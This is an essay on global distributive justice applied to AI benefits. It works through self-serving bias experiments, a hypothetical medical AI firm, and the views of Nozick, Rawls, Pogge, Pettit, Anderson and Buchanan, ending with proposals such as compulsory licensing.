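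Choosing without knowing which position you hold is called choosing behind a veil of ignorance, and it reduces self-serving bias outside climate policy too. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked people how to allocate scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants opposed favouring the young, but supported it when they had to imagine not knowing their own age.

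### Rich and poor players facing the same loss

Choices in a threshold game cost people money, unlike answers to a survey. In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2011), Alessandro Tavoni, Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put nothing, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 50 percent chance of losing it all.

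The experimenters created inequality by fixing what players paid in the first three rounds. In unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, so the poor players had €28 left and the rich ones €40 when they began making their own choices. In equal groups, everyone paid €2 a round and had €34 left. Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. In another version, players could make two non-binding announcements during the game about how much they meant to pay. Seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups then reached the target. The successful unequal groups tended to even out their wealth during the game, and their rich players signalled early that they would pay more.

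No one asked the players what was fair, so the game cannot show that bias caused the failures. Bias could have done so, because the players could define an equal share in two ways. After the three fixed rounds, the group still needed €84. Players could each pay the same amount from then on, which is €14. Or they could count the earlier payments and make everyone's total the same, in which case each rich player would pay another €20 and each poor player another €8.

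| What a player ends with | Rich player | Poor player |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays any more (average outcome) | €20 | €14 |
| Equal payments from now on | €26 | €14 |
| Equal payments over the whole game | €20 | €20 |

Both rules treat the players equally in some sense, but on average the first gives the entire gain from cooperation to the rich and the second gives it all to the poor. A rich player who thinks the past is irrelevant and a poor player who thinks it is decisive may both be sincere.

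With only ten groups per version, chance could easily produce a difference between five successes and two. Success rates also depend heavily on the game's details. In an earlier game with the same target and 50 percent risk, Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) found that only one of ten groups of equal players succeeded. Their players chose freely from the first round, whereas Tavoni's equal groups began with three rounds of adequate payments.

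Groups can cooperate despite inequality. Milinski, Röhl and Marotzke (2011), in *Cooperative Interaction of Rich and Poor Can Be Catalyzed by Intermediate Climate Targets*, found that rich players would make up for what poor players failed to pay if the group also had to meet an intermediate target or risk an earlier loss. An early deadline may help because it exposes a shortfall while the rich still have time to cover it. Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013) found that groups did badly when the poor players also faced the greater risk, which leaves rich players with less reason to contribute.

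### Good faith on both sides

Nobody appears to have run experiments like these on AI rules or the division of AI's benefits. The design Kriss and colleagues used would be easy to adapt. Researchers could ask Americans, Chinese and Pakistanis how two countries should share the cost of a freeze, and name the countries to only half of the respondents. For now, the findings apply to AI only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. The researchers who studied the lawsuit chose an ambiguous case file because they expected bias to be strongest where each side has many arguments available, and disputes over AI are also ambiguous and offer each side many arguments.

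In the hypothetical freeze, the leader may sincerely think it fair that both sides stop for a year, since the same rule applies to both. The latecomer may also sincerely think that restraint should fall on whoever is ahead, since the leader has already benefited from moving fast. Both can be honest and know the other's argument, but give it little weight. The latecomer then takes the leader's proposal as a demand for obedience, and the leader takes the latecomer's objection as an excuse, because people notice bias in their opponents far more readily than in themselves. Mistake theorists would recommend more information, which may make the bias worse, and conflict theorists would wrongly suspect bad faith.

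None of this shows that either side is wrong. A mill worker with damaged lungs has an obvious interest in believing that the owner owes him compensation, and he may be right. His interest explains why he finds the argument convincing, but whether the argument is sound depends on what the owner knew and did. He may also have learned things about the dust from working in it that the owner never learned. But the experiments do undermine the use of confidence as evidence. If a latecomer feels certain that restrictions are unfair, or a leader feels certain that they are fair, that certainty is weak evidence, because each would probably feel it whether or not the restrictions were fair.

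The disguised answer is not necessarily right either. Kriss and colleagues did not offer 34 percent as China's proper share, and a judgement that leaves out past emissions may be impartial because it is uninformed. Views that go against a person's interest are more informative. The 2004 climate questionnaire also asked respondents for their own views on equity. *On the Importance of Equity in International Climate Policy* (Lange, Vogt and Ziegler, 2006) analysed those answers and found that people from richer countries were more in favour of equal emissions per person in the long run, although that rule would cost the rich blocs more than any of the others. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who endorse a principle that applies only in the distant future give up very little today.

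## Who has a claim to the benefits?

A claim to a share of a technology's gains needs an argument, however confidently it is made. An invented case makes the main arguments easier to compare. A firm has spent $5 billion on an AI system that diagnoses tuberculosis and heart disease and plans treatment about as well as a specialist. Each consultation costs the firm $2 in computing. In rich countries it charges $42 and sells 25 million consultations a year, so it earns $1 billion a year above its running costs and will recover its investment in five years. Clinics in poor countries could use another 100 million consultations a year but can pay only $1 for each. The firm refuses to serve them. Doing so would lose it $100 million a year, and recovering its investment would take just over five and a half years instead of five.

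Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, so they would probably say that the firm owes those patients something. By a benefit they mean something a person can actually use. They limit the claim to transformative technologies that could do enormous good, so we will assume that the firm's system is one use of a general AI model. They give five grounds for the claim, which differ in whom they cover and whether they expire.

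| Ground | Premise | Whom it covers | Does the claim run out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Everyone has a right to the essentials of a decent life | People who lack them | Yes, once they have them |
| Beneficence | People should do great good when it costs them little | Everyone | No |
| Luck of birth | It is unfair to be worse off than others through no fault of one's own | Everyone with worse chances through bad luck | Only if chances become equal |
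| Shared knowledge | People who contribute to a joint effort should get something back | All contributors, which may mean everyone | No |
| Unjust global institutions | Those who take part in an unjust system should help correct it | People the system treats unjustly | Yes, if the system becomes just |

### Need, benefit and luck

The human rights argument draws on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The article gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision because they thought their countries could not develop without access to science. René Cassin, the French jurist who helped draft the Declaration, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind. Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors, so both the patients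 and the firm can cite it.

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) made the right to benefit from science binding on the states that ratified it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) argue that this right and the treaty's duty of international cooperation make closing the AI divide a legal obligation rather than charity. The treaty is a weak instrument for closing that divide. It commits states only to making progress within their resources and sets no amounts, and the United States, home of most leading AI companies, signed it but never ratified it.

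The moral argument doesn't depend on the treaty. If people have a right to basic health care, and a technology is the only way to provide it, they have a claim to the technology. Most people would accept this for a drug that is the only cure in an epidemic, even if its owner objected. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet the only way to fulfil most rights, so they argue that people can also have a claim to a technology when it is the best feasible means. The medical AI may qualify, because more doctors would also save these patients but take a decade to train. Whether it does depends on the clinic, since a correct diagnosis does little for a patient if there are no drugs.

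One objection is that human rights bind states, not firms. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when a state cannot or will not act, the duty passes to whoever is best able to help. Their reply supports a duty for the firm, but duties to provide aid usually leave the giver some choice about how to give it. The firm might therefore meet its duty in full by spending its $100 million a year on mosquito nets, without treating any of these patients.

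The beneficence argument has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is act consequentialism, which holds that everyone must always bring about the best overall outcome. This would settle the matter against the firm, but many philosophers find it far too demanding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on the weaker principle that you should do something extraordinarily good if you can do it with little sacrifice. One objection is that advanced AI is expensive to build. They answer that the sacrifice should be judged relative to the good the AI does.

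This answer makes the mild principle as demanding as the one it replaced. If only the ratio matters, a nurse would have to give away half her salary whenever the money would save enough lives. They acknowledge a rival view, on which absolute cost always counts, but say it needs more scrutiny. On either view, this firm has a poor excuse, because it would only have to wait about seven months longer for its money. A start-up that the same subsidy would bankrupt has a much better excuse.

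The third argument concerns the luck of where people are born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country, according to UNICEF figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. Luck egalitarians think it unfair for anyone to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. If people with good luck should help correct this unfairness, and access to technology affects life chances, then they should share technology.

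One objection is that luck egalitarians could call for sharing money instead of technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology affects which opportunities people have later, and that rich countries are not making the transfers that could replace it. The second point is stronger, because if a cash grant would do more for a village than the medical AI, luck egalitarians have good reason to prefer cash. A deeper objection is that bad luck can be unfair without giving anyone else a duty to fix it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mostly maintain that fairness is a weighty reason to act, then turn to their other arguments for support.

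Sufficientarians want everyone to reach a threshold, such as freedom from poverty or a minimally decent life, and do not object to inequality above it. Suppose the firm has served every clinic and then sells a treatment that adds twenty years to a life in Norway and five in Malawi. If Malawians already live decently, a sufficientarian would not object to this difference, but a luck egalitarian would. This is awkward for luck egalitarians, because destroying the treatment would remove the inequality while helping nobody. Most reply that fairness is one value among several and that the extra years outweigh it.

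The threshold view also faces a difficulty when technology keeps improving, because what counts as a decent life depends partly on what is possible at the time. Nobody in 1900 had a claim to antibiotics, for example. If AI makes specialist diagnosis cheap, basic care may come to include it. A claim that seems limited now can therefore grow, so the two views differ less in practice than they first appear to.

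### The inventor's title

All three arguments concern people's needs or prospects and who could improve them. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, thought justice depended instead on how people came by what they hold. On his entitlement theory, a holding is just if the owner acquired it fairly from nature, received it in a voluntary transfer, or got it back as redress for an earlier wrong.

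*Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts his best-known example, which involves the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Income is first distributed in whatever way you think just. A million fans then each pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, and he ends up with $250,000. If the fans were entitled to their money and gave it willingly, it is hard to say what made the new distribution unjust, and restoring the original one would require constant interference with what people choose to do. The firm's patients likewise paid $42 each because they wanted the diagnosis. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that such exchanges also affect people who took no part in them, including children who will grow up in a less equal society.

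Nozick also discussed a case very similar to that of the medical AI. A researcher makes a drug from easily available chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. In Nozick's view he wrongs nobody, because the sick are no worse off than if he had never made it. But the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, because others would have had the water if he had not claimed it. Nozick called this limit on ownership the Lockean proviso, after John Locke. On this theory the firm, like the researcher, may turn the clinics away.

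The theory gives inventors weaker claims than it seems to, though. Nozick thought patents should not stop people who make the same invention independently, and should expire around the time someone else would have made it. Rival AI developers often trail the leader by months, but they learn from the leader, so independent discovery would take longer. Even so, the leader's exclusive right might last only a few years, rather than the twenty that patent law usually grants.

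The drug researcher's materials were also plentiful, while AI chips are scarce and the patient records used in training came from other people. Scarce chips alone probably don't change the verdict, because Nozick did not count a reduced chance to acquire something as the relevant kind of harm. The use of records taken without permission might change it. But Nozick never spelled out his principles of acquisition and redress, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so his theory does not settle whether the firm's ownership is legitimate.

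Patents are usually defended mainly as an incentive to invest, rather than as a recognition of ownership. If the firm could not expect its $1 billion a year, it would not have spent the $5 billion, and nobody would have the system. This argument justifies a reward large enough to attract the investment, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept such a reward. They think inventors should get a fair return, perhaps a much larger share than anyone else, and reject only the claim that inventors have a right to keep all the benefit.

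The incentive argument gives the firm a weak reason to refuse clinics that would never pay $42. The firm has a better reason to fear that its customers in rich countries will find a way to pay $1 instead. If one in five did, it would lose $205 million a year, twice the cost of serving the clinics. It can fairly ask for protection against resale.

Markets spread most of the value of inventions beyond the inventors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created in the second half of the twentieth century, and that most of the rest reached consumers, largely as lower prices. But a clinic that can't afford an invention gets none of that value until the price falls far enough.

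### A debt for shared knowledge

The fourth argument for the universal claim answers Nozick partly on his own terms, because it is also based on history but counts the contributions of many people besides the inventor. The firm trained its system on two centuries of published medicine. Under a long-standing norm of science, which the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, those who draw on the common pool of knowledge should add to it. Living people contribute too, including the teachers who educated the engineers, the miners who dug up the metals in the chips and the taxpayers who funded the research. If contributors to a joint effort should get something back, the firm owes something to all of them.

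Nozick objected to arguments of this kind. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. Even if you have enjoyed listening for months, Nozick thought you need not give up a day to run it when your turn comes, because people cannot create an obligation by giving you something you never asked for. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology developers, unlike the listener, actively seek out the benefit. The firm gathered medical knowledge on an industrial scale and made a commercial product from it. They add that Nozick was asking whether others could force you to contribute, so an unenforceable duty of fairness would survive his objection.

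Nozick himself doubted that adding your work to something makes all of it yours. He asked whether, if he poured a can of tomato juice into the sea, he would own the sea or merely have wasted his juice. The firm's $5 billion is a much larger contribution, but the medical knowledge it was added to is still mostly other people's work.

The harder objection is that some people, such as a fisher on a remote island, have contributed nothing to medical AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two answers. The first is that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so sharing the benefits widely is the best practical way to make sure that contributors get their due. The second is that all humanity may own the earth's natural resources in common, as Thomas Paine argued in 1797, in which case the fisher has a claim to a return on the metals in AI chips.

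The practical answer is not very convincing, because a hospital that supplied ten million scans plainly contributed more than the fisher, even if two million teachers cannot be ranked. Reciprocity would therefore give the largest share to hospitals, universities and engineers, most of them in rich countries, while the luck argument would give it to people with the worst prospects. The grounds imply that the firm owes something but differ on whom it should pay first.

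The firm could also provide what it owes without sharing its knowledge. If the full model could help someone design a pathogen, the firm could keep it private and supply consultations instead. Poor countries would then benefit from the model without gaining the capability themselves, which many of their governments would dislike.

### The worst-off at home

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which set the terms of the modern debate, the American philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, then adopt the difference principle, which permits inequalities in income, wealth and similar goods only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

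Rawls applied his principles to society's "basic structure", meaning major institutions such as the constitution, property law and the economy. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argues that AI has become part of that structure. Algorithms help decide who gets a loan, welfare support or bail, decisions that affect the whole course of people's lives. Gabriel concludes that an AI system with such a role should leave the worst-off as well off as any alternative design could, and that improving on the status quo is not enough.

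Suppose the firm's home country has four options, with invented scores for the health of three equally large groups.

| Option | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical AI | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| The firm sells it to whoever can pay | 11 | 26 | 50 | 87 |
| The firm sells it, but also adapts it for public clinics, which get it free | 16 | 25 | 40 | 81 |
| Everyone gets it free, and the firm stops improving it | 13 | 22 | 31 | 66 |

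Someone who wants the largest total would pick the second option, and someone who wants the smallest gap between top and bottom would pick the fourth. The difference principle selects the third because it gives the worst-off their highest score, 16. The principle allows the firm a profit, since without one the bottom group would fall to 13. It rejects the second option, even though that option leaves nobody worse off than they would be without AI.

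Gabriel thinks that redistribution afterwards is necessary but comes too late for some harms, so taxes could not fully compensate the poor if the government chose the second option. If the firm trained its system on patients from wealthy districts and the system misses heart disease in patients from poor ones, money does not correct the diagnosis. It also does not restore the self-respect of people whom a system has treated as bad risks.

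Nozick objected to any principle that selects a distribution from a table like this one, because the figures do not show how people came to have their shares. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, the difference principle favours a distribution in which a person spends a week of every month in near-slavery. Rawls can answer this example because he put basic liberties first. His answer is less complete for an engineer who objects that the table does not show who built the system. He would reply that talent and upbringing are largely luck, and that her fair reward is whatever just rules would have led her to expect.

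### Does justice stop at the border?

Rawls deliberately limited his principles of distributive justice to residents of a single country, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he explained why. He thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. In his example, two countries start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, the other prefers a slower, pastoral life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first to benefit the second. The example is less persuasive for people who had no part in the choice, such as children or the subjects of the undemocratic states that Rawls treated as well ordered.

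He did require richer peoples to respect human rights and to help "burdened societies", which lack the institutions or resources to govern themselves decently. The duty to help ends once a society can govern itself decently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains, and technical advice may fulfil it better than money. A poor but decently governed country would therefore have no claim of justice to the medical AI just because its citizens die younger than Norwegians.

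Thomas Nagel went further in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). A state forces its laws on its citizens in their name, so they can demand a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. Nobody asks foreigners to accept the laws as their own, so the state owes them only respect for their basic human rights. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* describes the resulting division between humanitarian duties, which everyone owes to everyone until basic needs are met, and egalitarian duties, which concern how people's shares compare and hold only between fellow citizens. For Nagel, saving the tuberculosis patients abroad would be a humanitarian duty, but the gap between the AI's profits and foreigners' incomes would not be a matter of justice.

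*Nagel on Global Justice* (Pomona College, 2018) records a class discussion that found a perverse result. If citizens can demand equality because the laws are made in their name, a dictator's subjects seem to have a weaker claim to it than citizens of a democracy, though they probably need it more.

The British philosopher David Miller bases the distinction on nationality. He argues that members of a nation share a culture and special obligations to one another, and bear some responsibility for their nation's choices. He accepts duties to foreigners, including a global minimum of basic rights, but thinks principles that are right within a nation may be wrong between nations. All three statist positions allow for helping people who would otherwise die of a treatable disease. They differ from Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's position mostly on what people are owed beyond that help.

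Cosmopolitans reply that justice should not stop at national borders. Thomas Pogge argued in 1989 that nationality is an accident of birth, like race or social class, so by Rawls's own reasoning it cannot justify inequality. Charles Beitz had argued in 1979 that trade already joins countries in a single scheme of cooperation. If so, people choosing fair rules should not know their nationality either, and the difference principle applies to the whole world. The medical AI would then have to do as much as possible for the worst-off patients in any country.

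Brian Barry doubted that trade could support such demanding duties. Prehistoric peoples traded pottery and weapons over long distances, he noted, and nobody thinks this gave them duties of fair play to each other. Modern trade has far more rules. In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006), Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel disputed Nagel's conclusion and pointed to the World Trade Organization. A country that leaves the WTO risks losing its markets, so membership is hardly voluntary. WTO rules also require most members to protect patents, so the firm's power to refuse a clinic abroad may depend partly on global institutions.

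The last of the five grounds concerns the global economy. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that it must meet standards of justice because it involves large-scale cooperation, enforces its rules by coercion and deeply affects people who never chose it. They think it fails even modest standards, given that 650 million people go hungry and trade rules often protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poorer countries. Those who benefit from the system, as the firm does, should help put it right.

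One objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, is that the natural response to an unjust trade rule is to change the rule, and it is hard to see why anyone also needs a principle of equal shares. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would answer that states have had decades to change the rules, and that when they fail to, the duty extends to others with the power to help. That answer supports doing something in the meantime, but it doesn't settle whether the firm should subsidise clinics or lobby for better trade rules.

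Pogge's later work, *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), makes the more serious accusation that rich states actively harm the poor through rules they impose. For example, international law lets whoever seizes control of a country sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards coups. Rajczi, in *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice*, notes Pogge's point that even people who think they owe strangers almost nothing may owe the poor a good deal, since nearly everyone accepts a duty not to cause harm. Critics such as Alan Patten and Mathias Risse asked what the harm should be measured against, since the poor may be worse off than under ideal rules and still better off than with no global economy.

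Simon Caney's case for distributive justice does not depend on shared institutions. He imagines two societies, one rich and one very poor, that know of each other but have never interacted. Two people with the same abilities and needs, one in each society, lead very different lives, and he sees nothing that entitles the richer one to more. In the usual counterexample, Atlantis rises from the sea into a world that was already just, and each of its inhabitants holds a few diamonds. Most people think the Atlanteans do not have to share their wealth. But many would change their answer if the Atlanteans had a cheap cure for tuberculosis instead of diamonds, and people elsewhere were dying of the disease. This suggests that the intuition is about need more than equality, which favours the sufficientarian over both Caney and Nozick.

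### How much, from whom and with what say?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice*, a full theory of global justice identifies a problem and a solution, and specifies who is responsible and what each of them should do. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are strongest on the moral grounds and leave much of the rest open. They say everyone has a claim to "something significant". The amount depends on how urgent people's needs are, how large the gains are, who contributed and whether others are doing their part. They give no formula for combining these factors, so $100 million a year from the firm might be too little or more than its share.

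They assign the duty to "technologists", a term that covers engineers, executives, investors and policymakers. This is reasonable, since all of them shape who benefits, but each can claim that the responsibility lies with the others. If the home government could pay for the consultations but declines, the firm may have to pay instead. Whether people must do more than their fair share because others do less is itself disputed.

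The choice of institution is also open. A company could give the technology away, subsidise it, hand over part of the returns, or sell it at a price that does not unduly limit who can use it. Both philosophers work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. Their claim conflicts with an AI company's interest in keeping its profits, which makes it somewhat more credible. But the claim can also be met through ordinary sales, which such a company can accept more easily.

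Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat a say in how the technology is governed as a separate right from the claim to its benefits. Effoduh and colleagues include a voice in technical standards among their four tests of a just distribution, alongside who gets the benefits, who bears the burdens and whether poorer countries build their own capacity. The difference matters in the medical AI case because the firm could supply all 100 million consultations this year and the clinics would still have no way to stop it from withdrawing them the next.

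## When is unequal access unjust even if everyone gains?

Suppose the firm gives way and supplies all 100 million consultations a year for $1 each. Patients in poor countries are healthier, and the firm still earns $900 million a year above its running costs. Judged by who gets what, this is far better than turning the clinics away.

Even if everyone gains, the clinics may still end up weaker in another way, because they come to depend on the firm. Suppose their staff used to diagnose 60 of every 100 patients correctly, and with the system they get 90 right. Five years later, the health ministry has closed a training college that no longer seemed necessary, and staff working alone would get only 45 right. Losing the system would have meant 30 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients in the first year, and would mean 45 fewer now. If the firm asks for a higher price, or for the patients' records,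 the ministry can hardly refuse.

### The kindly master

Some philosophers, known as republicans (unrelated to the American party), think this dependence is wrong in itself, even if the firm never exploits it. Their tradition draws on the distinction in Roman law between free citizens and slaves. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, defines freedom as non-domination. You are free in a choice to the extent that nobody else can interfere in it without your permission or control. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving you about it. Someone who can do these things at will dominates you, whether or not they do them.

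The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the usual example, a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, this slave would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and stay in favour. Most people find that absurd. Similarly, when a colony neglected by its empire becomes independent, its own government may pass more laws than the empire did, yet few would say that the colonists had lost freedom.

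Critics reply that domination is only the risk of interference. If there is one chance in a thousand that the firm will cut off the clinics, they argue, it doesn't matter whether the risk is that low because its executives are decent or because a court would stop them. Republicans answer that a ministry that relies on decent executives has to keep them friendly, so it will hesitate to fine the firm or buy from a rival. This seems right, although a critic could count that hesitation as another harm caused by the risk and recommend much the same protections.

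Republicans disagree about which powers count as arbitrary. Some hold that power is acceptable if effective, publicly known rules control it. Others hold that the people it affects must control it themselves. For example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice. Bob can then refuse her a drink tonight, but only on her instructions. A binding price schedule might satisfy the first view, but the second would also require the clinics to have a part in setting it. A usage policy doesn't satisfy either view if the firm can rewrite it next month.

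### Dominated states

A people can control its own government and still be under someone else's power. Pettit's examples of these outside powers are stronger states, multinational companies and international agencies such as the World Bank. He thinks each people should be secure in a set of "sovereign liberties", meaning choices that all peoples can exercise at once, which excludes attacking a neighbour or emptying a shared fishery. His test is whether governments' representatives can speak frankly to each other, with none forced to plead or entitled to command.

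Pettit thinks that dominating a state is bad because of how it affects citizens, not in itself. If an outsider controls a government that its citizens would otherwise control, those citizens have less control over their own lives. A dictator who complains that foreigners dominate his country therefore has a weak case on his own behalf, though his subjects may have a strong complaint against both him and the foreigners.

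Laborde and Ronzoni (2016) argue in *What is a Free State?* that globalisation creates new opportunities to dominate states, and that people who live in a dominated state are exposed to domination themselves. The dominating party often doesn't have to act. Ronzoni (2024) explains in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* that a government may keep labour standards low simply because it expects a company to leave if it raises them. Argentina's offer of tax benefits and limited liability to AI companies could be an example, although its president seems to favour light regulation anyway.

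Ronzoni proposes strengthening states and backing them with common international rules, such as limits on the movement of capital. Other republicans think this gives states too central a role. According to *Free states for free citizens!?*, some favour decision-making across borders, and even a world federation. Pettit assumes states will remain, and recommends that weak states combine against strong ones because the strong may have too much influence over international bodies.

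He also wants aid to come from many states together, because a single benefactor can make the people it helps dependent on its goodwill. The American offer to share AI's benefits with allies and partners does not meet this condition.

### Standing as an equal

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reached a related conclusion by criticising luck egalitarians, who want to compensate people for bad luck. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she argues that their theory insults the people it is meant to help, because it bases their claim to compensation on their being inferior to others in talent or circumstances. She thinks egalitarians should aim to end oppression and build a community whose members deal with each other as equals. Philosophers call this relational equality because it concerns how people stand towards each other more than how much each has.

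Goods still matter on this view, because people need them to stand as equals. Anderson thinks citizens should have access throughout their lives to whatever they need to function as human beings, as participants in the economy and as citizens. That requires equal amounts of some things, such as votes, but only enough of most others. An American needs to read English to take part in society, but not a doctorate in literature.

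This changes the luck egalitarian's verdict on the treatment that adds twenty years to a life in Norway and five in Malawi. A relational egalitarian would first ask whether the gap lets Norwegians dominate Malawians or exclude them from anything important. If it doesn't, the gap may be acceptable. But Anderson's argument is about what citizens of a democracy owe each other, so extending it across borders requires a further argument, such as Pettit's.

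What counts as enough also changes as a technology spreads. A farmer who cannot read is not inferior to anyone in a village where nobody reads, but once her neighbours start making written contracts, she has to trust someone else to tell her what she is signing.

### The newly disabled

In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009) developed this point into a theory of how innovations should spread. They imagine that most people acquire biomedical enhancements that improve their thinking and communication. The enhanced people begin to work together in more complex and far more productive ways, and those without the enhancements can't keep up, becoming in effect "the newly disabled". American law requires courthouses to have ramps because wheelchair users have a right to enter. Buchanan and colleagues argue that people shut out because they lack a powerful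 technology have the same kind of complaint.

The argument applies even if the excluded are not poor and lost nothing when the technology arrived. Suppose coffee exporters start buying through AI agents that negotiate with the growers' own agents. Growers who have agents get better prices. A grower without one still sells to a visiting trader, and may get a little more because fewer people are selling to him. When nearly all the growers have switched, the trader stops coming. Nobody was worse off at first, but her neighbours' access to agents has left her without a buyer.

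Her case also suggests a remedy that Buchanan and colleagues leave aside: changing the market so that growers can trade without an agent, much as a ramp changes a building so that more people can enter. Someone could keep a Tuesday market open, or require exporters to accept offers by telephone. This would be cheaper than giving every grower an agent, though the cost per person would rise as fewer people used it.

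Buchanan and colleagues begin with extreme deprivation, which nearly every theory of justice condemns, without trying to settle which theory is correct. They then add two further wrongs: seriously unjust inequalities of political power and exclusion from the main forms of cooperation. They do so partly to win support from people in rich countries, who are more likely to worry about these two wrongs than about hunger. No proposal can succeed without their support.

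They also reject banning technologies that might increase inequality. Nobody can reliably predict an innovation's effects, and forbidden research tends to move to another country. Some inventions also reduce injustice. Cheap calculators help people who are bad at arithmetic, and phone cameras make it harder for police to lie about what they did. So Buchanan and colleagues concentrate on spreading inventions faster. Papaioannou, a later writer on innovation, thinks that working for justice at that stage starts too late. According to a description of Papaioannou's book, relations between innovators, regulators and the public should already be fairly equal while people are developing the technology.

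### A procedure for slow diffusion

The proposal is a treaty body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation. Its main tool would be the compulsory licence, with which a government lets other manufacturers make a patented product without the owner's consent. Members of the World Trade Organization already have this power, as the Doha Declaration of 2001 confirmed, but a poor state that uses it alone may face retaliation from the patent owner's home government. The institute would give such a state international backing, in these steps:

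1. The institute's staff put an innovation that is spreading too slowly on a watchlist and tell the producer privately.
2. If access does not improve, they issue a public warning.
3. The institute's head proposes a licence for a named product in a named country for a fixed period. Anyone may comment, probably for 45 to 60 days.
4. An assembly votes on the proposal, and a tribunal can review whether the institute followed its own procedures.
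5. The producer gets another chance to change its policy, and the country's government then decides whether to issue the licence.
6. Other manufacturers receive the licence free or for a nominal fee and compete, which should bring the price down.

A licence would last between one and ten years and apply only where access was inadequate, so a company could lose its exclusive rights to a malaria drug in Malawi and keep them in Germany. Buchanan and colleagues expect licences would rarely be issued, because most companies would cut their prices first.

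Buchanan and colleagues want the institute to pay the patent owner more than the usual royalty of 2 to 5 percent but less than the full monopoly price, though they give no formula. Paying nothing would discourage research into poor people's diseases, break existing treaties and lose the support of rich countries, while the full monopoly price would use public money to reward the behaviour that the institute exists to prevent. The institute would pay the owner directly, because manufacturers who owed a royalty would add it to the price.

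The assembly would have 32 members, with eight each from industrialised countries, developing countries, non-governmental organisations and companies that hold patents. The ozone fund, which gives rich and poor states equal numbers of seats, was one model. To authorise a licence immediately, the assembly would need a super-majority overall and a majority in three of the four groups. Developing countries and NGOs would therefore also need the support of most of the industrialised countries or most of the companies.

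Buchanan and colleagues designed this rule so that no single group has a veto, but a fairly small coalition could still block a licence. If four industrialised countries and four companies vote no, neither group has a majority in favour, so the proposal fails even if the other 24 members support it. The alliance they worry about, between drug companies and their home governments, could probably find those eight votes. Buchanan and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule after a delay of perhaps a year, which would make the alliance less effective but leave patients waiting.

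A country that won the vote might still be afraid to use its licence. The treaty would therefore list forbidden forms of pressure, such as pulling other products from the country's market, threatening to cut its aid or withdrawing support on an unrelated issue. The ban would start as soon as the institute began to consider a licence. If a state complained, the case would go through conciliation, an arbitration panel and finally the tribunal. Offenders would go on a published probation list, and repeat offences would bring faster procedures and much higher penalties.

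These rules would catch clumsy threats. They would do less about the kind of power Ronzoni describes, where the weaker party anticipates what the stronger one wants. For example, a minister who depends on a foreign government's aid may never ask for the licence, even though nobody has broken a rule.

### Paying for results

The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed a reward instead of the threat that the institute relies on. Under his 2005 scheme, the inventor of a medicine could choose between an ordinary patent and a "Patent 2". An inventor who chose Patent 2 would publish everything about the drug and let anyone make it. An international fund would then pay the inventor in proportion to how much the drug reduced disease worldwide. A cure for a disease of the poor earns almost nothing at present, but it could become very profitable under this scheme.

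Buchanan and colleagues doubt that companies would choose this option. A company would have to trust governments to keep paying for decades, and governments have a poor record. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set rich countries an aid target of 0.7 percent of national product. In 2007 only five small European countries exceeded it, and the United States gave 0.16 percent. The company would also have to trust the measurements. If malaria deaths fall after a new drug arrives, bed nets and better roads may have caused part of the drop, and the assessors could save money by undervaluing the drug.

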